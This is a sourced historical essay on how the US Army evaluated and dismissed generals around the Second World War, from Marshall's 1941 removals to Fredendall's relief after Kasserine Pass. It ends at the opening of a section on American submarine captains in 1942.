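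Marshall approved the rule that the board should judge an officer by his present work, whatever he had done before. In effect, this meant that a good record proved little about whether a man could do a job that had changed. The rule saved a great deal of argument, because when friends and congressmen wrote in to defend officers with excellent records, Marshall's office could reply that the records were irrelevant.

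Between June and November 1941, the army removed 195 regular officers, or 1.3 per cent of the regular officer corps. Marshall had told Congress to expect about 1 per cent. The count begins before the law passed, so some of these men presumably left under the old procedure. Over the same months the army removed 269 National Guard and Reserve officers, for whom it already had simpler rules.

| Rank | Regular Army | National Guard and Reserve |
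|---|---|---|
| Colonel | 31 | 6 |
| Lieutenant colonel | 117 | 8 |
| Major | 31 | 14 |
| Captain | 16 | 60 |
| First lieutenant | 0 | 84 |
| Second lieutenant | 0 | 97 |
| Total | 195 | 269 |

These total 464. Thomas Ricks, a journalist whose book *The Generals* (2012) is an influential account of Marshall's dismissals, writes in a HistoryNet article that Marshall put the number he forced out before the war at 600 or more. It is not clear who the others were.

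Guardsmen complained that the regulars were victimising them, although the Guard lost a smaller share of its officers than the regulars did, about three-quarters of 1 per cent. Their complaint was mostly about division and regimental commanders, whom Lesley McNair, the head of training, could move without any new law. According to HistoryNet, very few of the Guard's senior officers passed the test of the manoeuvres, and Marshall removed the rest. Some had got their posts through state politics. Others had been able officers in the First World War but had hardly commanded anything since. According to the Center of Military History's official history of the army's ground forces, only 6,800 of the 17,752 officers serving with the Guard in September 1941 had had the chance to complete a course at a service school.

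These men had powerful friends, and when one state's entire congressional delegation came to protest about a general, Marshall told them that "if he stays, I go, and if I stay, he goes." But he could be flexible. One division commander relieved a brigadier general who sat in his state's legislature, was often away on political business, and had neglected his division's training. An advisory board of former Guard and Reserve officers thought it unwise to discharge him. Marshall agreed, and the army found the general another post.

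To get young generals, Marshall needed more than the removal of 195 people. He also needed the power to promote officers out of turn, and in 1940 the chairman of the House Military Affairs Committee was holding up his bill. Senator James Byrnes bypassed the chairman by adding one innocuous-looking sentence to an appropriations bill. Marshall later said that this had let him promote Dwight Eisenhower past more than 350 more senior officers. Those officers kept their ranks and mostly their jobs, so no count of removals includes them, but being passed over hurt many of their hopes of high command much as removal would have.

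### Old men and old friends

Marshall based his case against older officers on the physical collapses he had seen in France in 1918, where he watched 27 of the 29 American divisions in battle. He later told Pogue that he thought a leader's qualities began to change at about 46 or 47, and that by sixty few men still had them (Kingseed 2009).

Marshall admitted that not everyone of that age was failing. He said "it was the average of that age that was lacking" and named George Patton as an exception. Patton, who was in his mid-fifties, kept bringing up the subject because he feared Marshall would apply the rule to him. An army with little time and poor tests can reasonably go by the average. It will lose some good commanders, and it can't find out how many because it never tries them in battle.

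Marshall turned sixty at the end of 1940 and saw that the argument applied to him too. He twice offered Roosevelt his resignation in favour of a younger man. Roosevelt listened both times and did nothing. Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins told Marshall that the president was laughing at him, because no politician ever resigned a job.

The army reassigned older officers instead of retiring them where it could. By the spring of 1942, 15,105 of the 18,084 officers in the corps areas (the administrative commands at home) were over the age limit for service with troops.

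The appointments that went wrong in 1940 and 1941 bear more directly on how far anyone could trust a peacetime record. Marshall had filled some of the new senior posts from memory, with old friends from Fort Leavenworth or from the First Army in France. Pogue writes that Marshall was "aghast when many of them broke under the pressure of their new duties." They had fine records, and the country was not yet at war. Marshall's personal knowledge of these men should have been better evidence than an average of their ratings, but some of it was twenty years old.

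Marshall removed some officers for saying that they couldn't do what he asked. Soon after the United States entered the war, he ordered a close friend to leave at once for an overseas post. The friend replied that he couldn't go, because his wife was away for a month and nobody had packed the furniture. Marshall telephoned to confirm this and retired him the next day. Ricks tells a similar story about Charles Bundel, the commandant at Leavenworth, who said that it would take eighteen months to bring the army's training manuals up to date. Marshall offered him three months and then four. Bundel insisted that it was impossible, and Marshall, who wanted people who would try, relieved him. Bundel may have been right about the manuals, and the conversation has no bearing on how he would have led troops.

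Pogue also thinks Marshall could hold an old fault against a man for too long. One officer believed he had lost a promotion because he had once declined a post Marshall suggested. He wrote to apologise, then wrote again. Marshall scrawled "He is a whiner. File" on the letter, and the man was still a colonel when the war ended.

### How the manoeuvres tested generals

Before 1940 the army had almost no way to watch a general handle a large force. Marshall wrote in his *Biennial Reports* that the four field armies had assembled once every four years, for two weeks, and had spent only about five of those days on any kind of action. In August 1941 parts of the Fourth Army opposed each other in exercises in Washington State. In September the Second and Third Armies, with more than 350,000 men between them, met in Louisiana, and in November the First Army faced a reinforced corps in the Carolinas.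 McNair's headquarters ran the exercises in Louisiana and the Carolinas.

McNair insisted that the manoeuvres be "free", meaning that he gave each commander a broad mission and let him decide how to carry it out as events developed. Earlier exercises had often followed a script, so they showed only whether a general could follow it. The army's inspector general thought the free manoeuvres were much better at making commanders feel responsible for the result and at helping headquarters judge who was fit to command.

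The umpires mostly judged units in the field rather than the generals. In February 1941 McNair had moved most of the umpires from headquarters above the battalion to moving units, where they marked the fall of artillery fire and settled local fights. McNair and his deputy, Mark Clark, judged the generals. They held a critique as soon as each exercise ended and circulated copies of it, and afterwards McNair wrote privately to the opposing commanders. He kept his frank criticism for these letters because in 1940 one general had berated his principal commanders in front of their subordinates, and Marshall had forbidden a repeat.

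According to the Center of Military History, McNair told the two sides in Louisiana that both had sent troops into action before finding out where the enemy was strong. He said they had also scattered their efforts, gathered too little intelligence and ignored the danger from the air. Because both sides made the same mistakes, his criticisms are better evidence about the army's training than about either commander.

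Umpires also penalized some mistakes too lightly, so a general who packed his roads and moved fast could look better than a careful one. Vehicles drove close together in columns, which in war would have exposed them to disastrous air attack. At the end of November, a week before Pearl Harbor, McNair said that umpires would have to start putting vehicles out of action as a penalty for air attack and artillery fire.

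The commanders were also tested under different conditions. In the second phase of the Louisiana manoeuvres, Walter Krueger's army was twice the size of Ben Lear's and had Patton's armoured division, according to HistoryNet. Krueger's success is therefore weak evidence that he was the better general. Time's 1941 report *Army Discipline Wanted* mentions that Hugh Drum of the First Army had got his own manoeuvres postponed from summer to autumn. This gave him more time to train and a chance to study what had happened in Louisiana.

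McNair may also have read some of the results the way he wanted to. He championed anti-tank guns and concluded that the manoeuvres had shown them to be superior to tanks. Defense Media Network notes that combat later showed otherwise. If a capable man could misjudge weapons from an exercise, even though weapons are fairly easy to compare, he could presumably misjudge officers too.

Testing generals was only part of McNair and Marshall's purpose in holding the manoeuvres. When a senator asked Marshall why the army paid for exercises in which the troops made so many errors, he answered, "I want the mistake down in Louisiana, not over in Europe." He also thought of the manoeuvres as a "combat college for troop leading", according to a summary of Gabel's history of them. But a general who thinks his career depends on the result has good reason to avoid the risks he should take in order to learn.

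### Thirty-one of forty-two

Popular accounts often say that 42 generals commanded divisions, corps or armies in the manoeuvres and that Marshall got rid of 31 of them. The figure probably comes from Gabel's *The U.S. Army GHQ Maneuvers of 1941* (1991), the army's official history of the exercises, which has an appendix on the later careers of the principal officers. Other writers have interpreted the figure quite differently.

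Ricks says only that 11 of the 42 went on to command in combat. HistoryNet's article on the manoeuvres says that Marshall relieved the other 31 or pushed them aside "to make way for younger officers". Defense Media Network cites the same number as an example of how ruthlessly the army dealt with "command deficiencies", and says they either lost their posts or got new ones that ended their careers. The two articles therefore differ on whether the 31 generals were removed for their age or for incompetence.

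Ricks's wording is the safest. Subtracting eleven from forty-two leaves thirty-one generals, but a general could miss combat for many reasons, including illness, retirement, or a job training troops at home. Drum, for example, commanded an army in the manoeuvres but never led one in the war. Kingseed explains that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted to send Drum to China, and that Drum let Marshall know he would rather not spend the war in a backwater. Marshall thought that no officer should choose his assignments in a crisis, and advised Stimson to drop him. Drum's performance in the Carolinas does not seem to have affected Marshall's advice.

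Other officers were in trouble before the manoeuvres began. Time's *Test in the Field* reported in 1941 that boards were already examining two brigadier generals and a colonel of the 35th Division, a National Guard division from the Midwest. McNair had been criticising its commander, Ralph Truman, for months. That summer some of Truman's men whistled at young women on a golf course in Memphis. Ben Lear, who commanded their army, was playing there and objected, and they told him to shut up. Lear made them walk fifteen miles of the way back to camp, and the newspapers portrayed him as a Prussian tyrant. McNair and Lear then proposed moving Truman to another post, and he applied to retire.

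None of these accounts states how many of the 31 were removed because of their age, but as early as October 1939 Marshall said that the army's line generals were "for the most part too old to command troops in battle".

 

Two years before the Louisiana exercises, then, Marshall already meant to replace most of the people who would command there. Age probably explains more of the 31 removals than anything the commanders did in the exercises, but it can't explain all of them. Krueger was sixty, and Marshall still gave him an army in the Pacific.

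Carlson reports Gabel's view that Marshall had already made his main choices and that the manoeuvres prepared those men for their jobs. Pogue's evidence fits this view. By 1941 Marshall's lists for important commands repeatedly included the same younger officers: Bradley, Patton, Eichelberger, Hodges, Collins and Eisenhower. Pogue says Marshall kept such names in a black book in his desk, though Ricks points out that nobody has found it. Patton commanded a division in the manoeuvres, but Eisenhower took part as Krueger's chief of staff, and Clark was one of the judges.

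Eisenhower remembered it differently. Decades later he said of the generals who did badly in Louisiana that Marshall "just took them and threw them out of the room". Both accounts could be true, since an exercise gives a chief of staff a good occasion to remove someone he already doubts. The supply of replacements also limited how many officers Marshall could remove. Before leaving Louisiana, McNair got permission for the army commanders to speed up resignations, but he warned Marshall against dismissing Guard officers wholesale because the army would soon run out of qualified regulars to replace them.

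### Dawley at Salerno

The historian Mark Calhoun notes in his study of McNair that once the army was overseas, Marshall relied more and more on the generals commanding there to say who should lead. The dismissal of Ernest Dawley shows what evidence they had.

Dawley's VI Corps landed at Salerno, south of Naples, on 9 September 1943, as part of Clark's Fifth Army. German counterattacks nearly broke through to the beaches, and Dawley lost his command after less than two weeks of battle. In the letter that praised his character, Eisenhower also told Marshall that Dawley became "extremely nervous and indecisive" in battle. Eisenhower wrote that the army had given its officers wartime rank to do wartime jobs, and that those who couldn't do them should return to their peacetime rank. He added that Dawley had done his best and would be heartbroken.

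The evidence for this came from a single battle. It is hard to tell whether a commander is hesitating because he has lost his nerve or because all his choices are bad. Clark, the relieved commander's immediate superior, was also fighting his first battle as an army commander.

In his memoirs, Eisenhower warned that removing a general could make the troops think their superiors were dissatisfied with them, and that a commander had to consider what a replacement would add. But he thought the lives of thousands of men mattered more than fairness to one general. John Lucas took over VI Corps, and his superiors removed him too, five months later at Anzio.

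Being relieved of command did not have to end a general's career. Ricks counts at least five generals who lost a combat command and later got another division. One of them, Terry Allen, lost command of the 1st Division in Sicily. Kingseed describes Allen as a born fighter who was weak on discipline and bad at working with others, so his superiors had reasons to want him out of that post even if they thought he could fight.

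### Did quick removal make better generals?

Ricks thinks Marshall's practice of removing commanders improved American generalship. He says Marshall learned it from John Pershing, who removed at least six division commanders and two corps commanders in France in 1918. Ricks argues that generals had good reason to take sensible risks when they knew they would be promoted quickly if they succeeded and removed if they failed. He quotes Wade Markel, a specialist in personnel policy, who wrote that under this system "the capable found a way to succeed". He also cites the German field marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, who said after his capture in 1945 that all the American corps commanders had been good.

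His main proof is Eisenhower, who rose from lieutenant colonel to supreme commander in a few years. Eisenhower's rise is a good argument for promoting people out of turn, but it has little bearing on dismissing them. The claim about risk is also doubtful, because fear of dismissal can push a general to attack but can also make him avoid any plan that might visibly fail. The historian Russell Weigley judged American generals in Europe "competent but addicted to playing it safe", and Weapons and Warfare's *The Marshall system and the new model American general*, which otherwise defends the dismissals, accepts much of that criticism.

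Carlson objects that the system was less strict than Ricks makes it sound. He studies six commanders who he thinks failed: Fredendall, Lucas, Clark, Bradley, Courtney Hodges and Simon Buckner. He argues that personal connections helped all six get their commands, often at the expense of practical considerations such as experience. Connections also protected some of them afterwards. Fredendall and Lucas, who led corps, lost their jobs. Clark, Hodges and Bradley, who led armies or an army group, kept theirs, and Buckner died in action.

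Clark's rise shows how connections could help an officer. He was a lieutenant colonel when he joined McNair's staff in the summer of 1940, and within a year he was a brigadier general and McNair's deputy. McNair was going deaf and often sent Clark to see Marshall in his place, so Clark spent hours with the man who chose the army's generals. Other officers resented this and complained of a "palace guard". But Marshall also saw Clark do difficult work well, and it is hard to separate favouritism from first-hand knowledge. J. Lawton Collins and Matthew Ridgway worked in Marshall's office, and Carlson considers both exceptional corps commanders. Six failures can show that well-connected men sometimes did badly, but to show that connections led Marshall to choose worse generals, Carlson would need to compare these men with generals who had no connections.

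Carlson is more convincing about who kept their jobs, and his findings there support Ricks. He calls Ricks "essentially correct" that Marshall set a high standard which the army later failed to maintain. He also thinks that the American corps and division commanders were generally outstanding, and that the generals above them were much more uneven. The army dismissed corps and division commanders but not the generals above them, so this difference is what one would expect if dismissal worked. There are other explanations, since an army group is harder to command than a division and very few people were qualified to take one over.

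James Gavin, who commanded an airborne division, thought the army dismissed too many commanders. By his account, Eisenhower removed so many division commanders in 1944 and 1945 that he ran short of good ones. Gavin objected most to the removal of men who were leading new troops into their first battle, which he called "a luxury we cannot afford". Yet the day after D-Day, Gavin himself replaced a battalion commander who, when told to attack along a causeway, said that he did not feel well. Martin Blumenson, one of the army's official historians, went further than Gavin, concluding in 1971 that most of the dismissals had been unwarranted.

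Weapons and Warfare replies that Gavin and Blumenson overlook the harm done by leaving a failing commander in place, and that the dismissals opened the way for younger men, including Gavin. That is true, but it does not answer Gavin's point that in a first battle a superior sees a new commander and untried troops together and has to guess which is at fault. In 1941 Marshall's personnel staff had refused to let commanders remove inexperienced Reserve officers too quickly because it thought every officer should have at least three months to prove himself, but Dawley had eleven days.

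## What went wrong at Kasserine Pass, and did Fredendall's record give warning?

Eisenhower had about four months to watch Lloyd Fredendall at war before dismissing him, far longer than Dawley got at Salerno. But he hardly knew Fredendall when he first gave him a command, and relied on what others told him about Fredendall's peacetime career.

### The choice in September 1942

West Point expelled Fredendall twice for failing mathematics, according to Carlson, but in 1906 he came first of seventy candidates in the army's examination for new officers. During the First World War he taught tactics in France and led no troops in battle. By 1941 he had a reputation as a tough trainer. He commanded a division at home from 1940 and II Corps from July 1941, so by September 1942 he had practised corps command, the job in which he later failed, for more than a year.

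Fredendall's corps earned praise for its staff planning in the Carolina manoeuvres of November 1941. But at the Pee Dee River one of his divisions wasted its artillery on an enemy who was not there, which delayed its scouting, and then ran into opposing tanks. Near Camden his superiors warned him about a gap between his corps and the next one, but he did nothing about it, and nearly twenty of Patton's tanks drove through. Carlson suggests that Fredendall was thinking about his own plans and too little about what the enemy might do. This is the closest thing in his peacetime record to a warning of what happened in Tunisia. However, McNair had criticised both sides in Louisiana for similar faults, and Fredendall's side eventually surrounded the tanks.

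Soon after the manoeuvres, McNair wrote to Marshall about Fredendall, "I wish that there were more like him." Marshall already favoured Fredendall, though he was in his late fifties and older than most of the men Marshall was promoting. Marshall reportedly told a staff meeting, "I like that man: you can see determination all over his face." When Marshall asked Mark Clark in the summer of 1942 who should command in North Africa, Clark named Fredendall, Patton and Joseph Stilwell.

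Eisenhower first chose another general, Russell Hartle, to capture the Algerian port of Oran. On 26 September Marshall wrote that this "disturbs me greatly". He thought Hartle had done all right in Ireland, but had given "a decidedly mediocre performance" in cleaning up his unit and providing adequate leadership. Marshall offered to send almost anyone Eisenhower named and suggested eight men. Eisenhower asked for one of them, Fredendall, on 1 October. Within a year and a half, Fredendall and two others on the list, Dawley and Lucas, lost command of a corps in battle. William Simpson and Courtney Hodges, also on the list, later led armies in Europe.

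Three weeks later Eisenhower told Marshall that Fredendall "was not one of those in whom I had instinctive confidence", though his opinion of Fredendall was improving.

### Oran

Fredendall's force landed near Oran on 8 November 1942 and took the city within days. Eisenhower then dropped his doubts about Fredendall, credited him with "brilliant leadership in a tough situation" and wanted him promoted to lieutenant general.

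Oran was a weak test of Fredendall's ability to fight the Germans. The defenders were French troops serving the Vichy government, and most of their commanders did not want to fight. Martin Blumenson, whose account of the campaign appears in the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Kasserine Pass Battles*, writes that the French equipment and methods dated from 1940. He adds that the American troops took their success as proof that they were ready for the Germans. Eisenhower drew much the same conclusion about Fredendall.

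Fredendall then settled into Oran's Grand Hotel, from which he sent dispatches headed "II Corps – In the field".

In a letter of 10 December 1942, Eisenhower ranked Patton first among his American commanders and Fredendall second. He did not think Fredendall had Patton's imagination in preparing for future tasks. Three weeks later he nevertheless chose Fredendall to lead the American troops in southern Tunisia, and told Marshall that his reasons were practical. II Corps headquarters was already helping to set up the new command, and Patton's troops were in Morocco, where they would have to fight if Spain joined the war on Germany's side.

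### The loss of Faid Pass

Two mountain chains, the Eastern and Western Dorsals, run roughly north to south through central Tunisia with a broad plain between them. In January 1943 General Jürgen von Arnim's German army held Tunis and the coast, and Erwin Rommel was retreating from Libya to join him. If the Allies broke through the passes in the Eastern Dorsal, they could separate the two German armies. Late that month Eisenhower put II Corps under Kenneth Anderson, the British general commanding First Army, with orders to protect the southern end of the Allied line.

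Fredendall's main striking force was the 1st Armored Division, led by Orlando Ward. The division fought in "combat commands", mixed groups of tanks, infantry and artillery that could operate separately. George Howe's official army history of the campaign, *Northwest Africa* (1957), follows these groups day by day in the chapter *Sparring Along the Eastern Dorsal*. Fredendall first planned to attack four places at once, two of them about a hundred miles apart. He suspended the plan when he had to lend Combat Command B to the French further north.

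He passed on that order by telephone on 19 January, in a code of his own. He told Paul Robinett, who led Combat Command B, to move "the walking boys, pop guns, Baker's outfit" and "the big fellows" to a place called M, and said that Robinett's boss should report to a French gentleman whose name began with J. Robinett complained that the message took him as long to work out as it would have taken the German commander. But more than 3,400 men were on the road that night, so the code probably did little harm. Robinett had more trouble with the conflicting orders that followed. On 22 January a French general told him to attack northwards and Fredendall told him to stop, and while the staffs argued he missed a chance to follow up a successful air strike.

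Fredendall next planned to capture Maknassy, a town near the southern end of the Eastern Dorsal. On 24 January he sent part of Ward's division to raid Station de Sened, a village on the way there. Ward and the French general Welvert objected that the raid would give away the larger attack. The raid itself went very well, with two Americans wounded and 96 prisoners taken. But when the Americans returned a week later, they found the village strongly defended. In four days of fighting they lost 331 men killed, wounded or missing, and they never reached Maknassy.

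The French wanted Fredendall to strengthen their garrison at Faid Pass, north of Maknassy, but he believed taking Maknassy would protect Faid just as well. On 30 January a German armoured division attacked the 1,000 French soldiers defending Faid and the passes on either side of it. Combat Command A, more than thirty miles away, arrived too late to help that day and put off its counter-attack until morning. By then the Germans had hidden anti-tank guns in the hills.

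Combat Command C was also approaching, but on the afternoon of 31 January Fredendall ordered it south towards Maknassy. According to Howe, the order rested on a belief that American troops were already getting behind the Germans at Faid, but the Germans had thrown them back. Welvert found the column's commander that night and persuaded him to query the order with Ward, who confirmed it. The French lost about 900 men killed or missing, and the Germans kept the pass.

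Fredendall also gave orders to Ward's subordinates without telling Ward. On 1 February he put a general from his own corps in charge of the Sened attack. That night Ward, unaware of this, sent the colonel on the spot different instructions. Kim (2017), in *The United States 1st Armored Division and Mission Command*, argues that the division had not established mutual trust with Fredendall before Faid, and that this prepared the way for the worse defeats two weeks later.

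### Eisenhower's letter of 4 February

After Faid, Blumenson says, Eisenhower questioned Fredendall's competence. He had other reasons for concern. Fredendall had put his headquarters in a narrow canyon near Tebessa, close to the Algerian border and nearly seventy miles behind the front. He put two hundred engineers to work carving shelters out of the rock. Fredendall said that German aircraft hunted for headquarters and that he could run the corps by telephone and radio. Eisenhower later recalled never seeing another headquarters of that level "so concerned over its own safety". He had also heard that Fredendall, whose immediate superior was the British General Anderson, was insulting the British.

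Eisenhower wrote to Fredendall on 4 February that he was worried some generals stayed too close to their command posts, and asked him to watch for the habit in his subordinates. He explained that a commander had to know the ground to react quickly to an enemy move, and added, "Generals are expendable just as is any other item in an army." He also brought up the remarks about the British and said the matter was "all cleared up".

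Carlson thinks Eisenhower was trying to correct Fredendall politely by describing Fredendall's fault as if it were other people's. If Fredendall believed he was running his corps properly, he could easily have missed the point. On the same day, Eisenhower again recommended promoting him to lieutenant general, to rank ahead of Patton.

Eisenhower's decision not to remove Fredendall then is understandable. Fredendall had won at Oran three months earlier, and the army chief of staff had recommended him. A warning might have been enough to correct his badly placed headquarters and rude remarks. The loss of Faid was a better reason to remove him, but Anderson and the French had shared in the decisions there. Eisenhower was also expecting a German attack, which made it an awkward time to change a corps commander. The attack came ten days after the letter.

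### Two hills at Sidi Bou Zid

On 11 February Fredendall sent Ward a written directive for containing the Germans at Faid Pass. Ward was to put most of an infantry battalion, a battery of guns and a company of tanks on Djebel Lessouda, and another infantry battalion on Djebel Ksaira. The two hills rose from the plain west of the pass, with several miles of open ground between them. A tank force near the village of Sidi Bou Zid would come to their help. Fredendall added by hand at the bottom that he wanted "a very strong active defense and not just a passive one".

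A corps commander normally left such details to his division commanders. Fredendall had recently visited Ward's headquarters near Sbeitla, but that was about thirty miles from the pass. General Lucian Truscott later described Fredendall as impatient with subordinates who knew the terrain better than he did.

By then the division lay scattered along the front.

| Part of the 1st Armored Division | Position on 13 February | Who controlled it |
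|---|---|---|
| Combat Command A | Sidi Bou Zid and the two hills | Ward, under Fredendall's detailed directive |
| Combat Command B, with 110 medium tanks | East of Maktar, well to the north | Anderson |
| Combat Command C | Near Hadjeb el Aioun, north of Sbeitla | Ward in name, largely Fredendall in practice |
| Division reserve | Sbeitla | Ward |

In the next chapter of the official history, *The Enemy Strikes at U.S. II Corps*, Howe calculates that the whole division, with 202 medium and 92 light tanks, matched the Germans in numbers. But its tanks had thinner armour and shorter-range guns, so it needed to outnumber the enemy where they fought.

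Two German armoured divisions attacked through Faid Pass early on 14 February, during a sandstorm. They drove round both hills and cut off the infantry on top. Lieutenant Colonel Louis Hightower counter-attacked from Sidi Bou Zid with 47 tanks and lost all but seven. The survivors fled towards Sbeitla.

Ward was confident about the second counter-attack he planned for the next day. Fredendall had asked for the return of Combat Command B, but Anderson released only one of its tank battalions. That battalion, which had never fought under its commander, crossed the plain in neat columns while German aircraft bombed it. German tanks then closed in from both sides. The battalion lost about fifty tanks, bringing the division's losses over two days to 98.

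Fredendall, Ward and Ward's subordinate Raymond McQuillin had told the men on the hills to wait for rescue. On the night of 15 February, about 300 of the 900 men on Lessouda escaped on foot. The force on Ksaira tried to escape the next night, and the Germans caught nearly all of it. The two infantry battalions lost about 2,200 men.

### Kasserine Pass

On 16 February Combat Command B rejoined Ward at Sbeitla, and for the first time the division fought as a single unit. That night German tanks approached, and many of McQuillin's men panicked when they saw his headquarters moving to the rear. Robinett's men held for most of the next day before Ward withdrew. Fredendall moved his own command post on 17 February and lost contact with his subordinates for about six hours.

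The Allies fell back to the Western Dorsal, where the two main gaps were at Sbiba and Kasserine. On the evening of 18 February Fredendall put Alexander Stark, an infantry colonel, in charge of everyone defending Kasserine Pass. Stark arrived the next morning as the Germans were attacking. His force was mostly engineers and infantry with little experience, and he split a fresh battalion between the two roads out of the pass. On 20 February German rocket launchers unnerved the engineers, their line collapsed, and Rommel's troops came through.

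Robinett blocked the road west to Tebessa. On the road north to Thala, a British armoured brigade under Charles Dunphie slowed the Germans on 21 February but lost most of its tanks. Forty-eight American guns arrived at Thala that night after a drive from western Algeria, and their shelling the next morning led the Germans to postpone their attack. Rommel called off the offensive that day because his men were tired, von Arnim was not co-operating, and Bernard Montgomery's British army was approaching his defences in southern Tunisia. His troops left early on 23 February. The Allies did not chase them and took another two days to realise that the battle had ended.

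Blumenson estimates that II Corps had about 30,000 men in the fighting and lost 300 killed, almost 3,000 wounded and nearly 3,000 missing, along with 183 tanks. The Germans lost about 1,000 men and 20 tanks.

### Harmon and the relief

By 20 February Anderson had lost confidence in Fredendall. He sent a British brigadier, Cameron Nicholson, to command the Allied troops west of the pass as Fredendall's representative. Two days later Fredendall went to ask a French general to defend Tebessa, and while he was away someone on his staff ordered the headquarters to move. He came back to find it half empty, with many of the radio operators already on the road.

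Eisenhower had meanwhile sent for Ernest Harmon, who commanded an armoured division in Morocco, to act as Fredendall's "senior assistant". When Harmon arrived, Fredendall asked him whether the headquarters should pull back. Harmon said "hell, no!" and Fredendall agreed to stay. Fredendall then gave Harmon control of the battle and slept for most of a day.

Rommel had already decided to withdraw when Harmon took over, so neither the handover nor Harmon's leadership can have affected the result much, although Patton wrote in his diary that "Harmon won the battle" and Bradley also gave him much of the credit. Fredendall's behaviour is still damning, because he asked Harmon, who had just arrived, whether to retreat and then gave him the battle to run. Fredendall had been under great strain for nine days and needed sleep, but a general in control of his corps would not have done this.

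Eisenhower was slow to act even then. On 22 February he assured Fredendall of his "every confidence". On 2 March he was advising Fredendall on how to choose subordinates, and a day later he told Marshall that he must either replace Fredendall or surround him with assistants steady enough to put up with his "idiosyncrasies". Harold Alexander, the British general who now commanded all Allied ground forces in Tunisia, visited II Corps and told Eisenhower, "I'm sure you must have better men than that." Anderson, Truscott, Harmon and Eisenhower's own chief of staff also wanted Fredendall to go. Patton had taken command of the corps by 6 March.

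### What was not Fredendall's fault

Eisenhower chose the Allied line. The Western Dorsal was easier to defend, but he wanted to stay close to the coast and give up no ground. He did tell Anderson at least three times, on 26 January and on 1 and 11 February, to keep the American armoured division concentrated. On 13 February he reviewed the dispositions at Fredendall's headquarters and missed any obvious fault in them, judging them "as good as could be made pending the development of an actual attack". He went on to Sbeitla and Sidi Bou Zid that night, a few hours before the Germans attacked.

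Anderson did more than anyone to weaken the division by holding the group with more than half of its medium tanks. He did so because intercepted German messages wrongly suggested an attack further north, through Fondouk. He and Eisenhower's intelligence chief believed them even though other sources pointed south. Fredendall's intelligence officer was also wrong, predicting a main attack on Gafsa, about sixty miles south-west of Faid. Analysts at the War Department in Washington came closest, expecting the main attack on the line from Sfax to Tebessa, which runs through Faid.

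The troops also had poor anti-tank weapons. Fredendall knew that the standard 37-millimetre anti-tank gun was too weak, and joked that the only way to hurt a German with one was to catch him and give him an enema. Bazookas, new shoulder-fired rocket launchers, reached Ksaira on 13 February, but nobody there knew how to use them, and the commander had planned the first lesson for the next morning. The day before the bazookas arrived, he had received 200 replacements, some without weapons and quite a few who had never fired a rifle.

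Air support was worse. The Americans at Sidi Bou Zid asked for it repeatedly on 14 February but saw only four friendly aircraft all day. During the fighting for Faid, American planes had bombed McQuillin's command post by mistake and American gunners had shot down one of their own aircraft.

Blumenson calls Fredendall arrogant and "perhaps less than stable". But he thinks the underlying cause of the defeat was that the Germans and Italians had built up their strength in Tunisia faster than the Allies, and had two armies there to the Allies' one.

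### What a better corps commander could have changed

A better general in Fredendall's place would probably still have lost the plain west of Faid. Without Combat Command B, Ward had about 92 medium tanks to face more than 200 German ones. No corps commander could have improved the American tanks' guns or convinced Anderson that an attack would come from that direction.

Fredendall could have lost far less, however. The 2,200 men who went missing with the two battalions on the hills made up about a third of the corps's casualties. His directive put them where the Germans could go round them, and made their survival depend on a rescue by forty or fifty tanks. Ward was closer to the ground and, if left to arrange the defence, could have adjusted the plan without asking permission. He might still have chosen the same hills, and his confidence on 15 February gives little reason to trust his judgement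 of the odds. Better use of Combat Command C at Faid might also have saved some of the French, though after the first day the chance of recovering the pass was slim.

Inexperience alone can't explain what happened to II Corps. At Sbiba, American infantry of the 34th Division, also new to battle, fought alongside British troops under a French corps commander, Louis-Marie Koeltz. German tanks attacked them on 19, 20 and 21 February and made no progress. The Americans there did have more time to prepare than Stark's men, and they had experienced soldiers beside them.

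The headquarters' distance from the front mattered because Fredendall rarely left it and tried to direct individual battalions from there. Moving it forward would not have helped if he had still stayed inside.

### The record and the warning

In 1942, a careful reader of Fredendall's file would have learned that he was a competent trainer, that a gap in one exercise had been ignored, and that he had not been tested under fire. Many generals who later did well had files no better than his. Carlson ranks Fredendall among the worst generals in American history but accepts that he looked like an ideal choice at the time.

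After the battle Eisenhower complained that Fredendall could not pick good men or build a team. That fault might have shown up earlier, because Fredendall had led a division and a corps for two years at home, but nobody seems to have reported it. McNair may have taken it for firmness, since he was still praising Fredendall's "force and decisiveness" in 1944. Fredendall's retreat to a bunker and his collapse of will at the worst point of the battle would have been much harder to see during maneuvers in the Carolinas.

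The case that Eisenhower showed poor judgement is stronger for January 1943 than for September 1942. In September he was choosing among men who had mostly never commanded in battle. By January he had evidence of how both Patton and Fredendall performed in war and had ranked Patton higher, but he gave Fredendall the harder job because of where their headquarters happened to be. By the second week of February, the bunker, the quarrels and the loss of Faid had given him further evidence.

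Eisenhower thought Fredendall would be good at training troops and asked Marshall to keep using him. Newspapers had credited Fredendall with stopping Rommel, and he came home to a hero's welcome. A few months later the army promoted him to lieutenant general and gave him the Second Army, a training command in Tennessee. He did well there, although McNair reprimanded him for insulting an officer in front of the man's subordinates during an exercise. In March 1944 Marshall suggested Simpson or Fredendall to lead an army in Normandy, and Eisenhower replied, "I much prefer Simpson to Fredendall."

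## Were American submarine captains timid in 1942, or doing what exercises had taught them?

Many of the captains who took American submarines to war in December 1941 had already held command for some time. Joseph Callaghan had commanded Porpoise since 1939, and Donald McGregor had commanded Gar since April 1941. They stayed in the same job when war began, whereas Burnside and Hooker moved up to bigger commands. Their superiors had also watched them make practice attacks at sea, so their peacetime records should have been a good guide to how they would perform in war, if such records ever are.

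The American submarine force began the war badly. In 1942 it sank 180 Japanese ships. Holwitt (2009) notes in *Execute Against Japan* that German U-boats sank as many Allied ships in two months of that year. He blames bad torpedoes, poor tactics and timid commanders. How much of the blame the commanders deserve is still in dispute, because the navy had spent years teaching them to be careful.

### What the exercises rewarded

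Before the war the navy expected its submarines to scout for the battle fleet and ambush enemy warships, and they practised this alongside many aircraft in the annual fleet exercises. According to Hoffman's *The American Wolf Packs*, the exercises convinced the fleet that aircraft could easily find a submarine. Shortly before the war, the commander of the submarines at Manila threatened to relieve any captain whose periscope was even sighted. Captains therefore practised attacking from deep water, aiming by sound instead of by periscope. The listening equipment was poor, and Hoffman doubts that the method was much use. They did not practise attacking on the surface at night, which the navy considered unsafe, although German U-boats were already doing it with great success.

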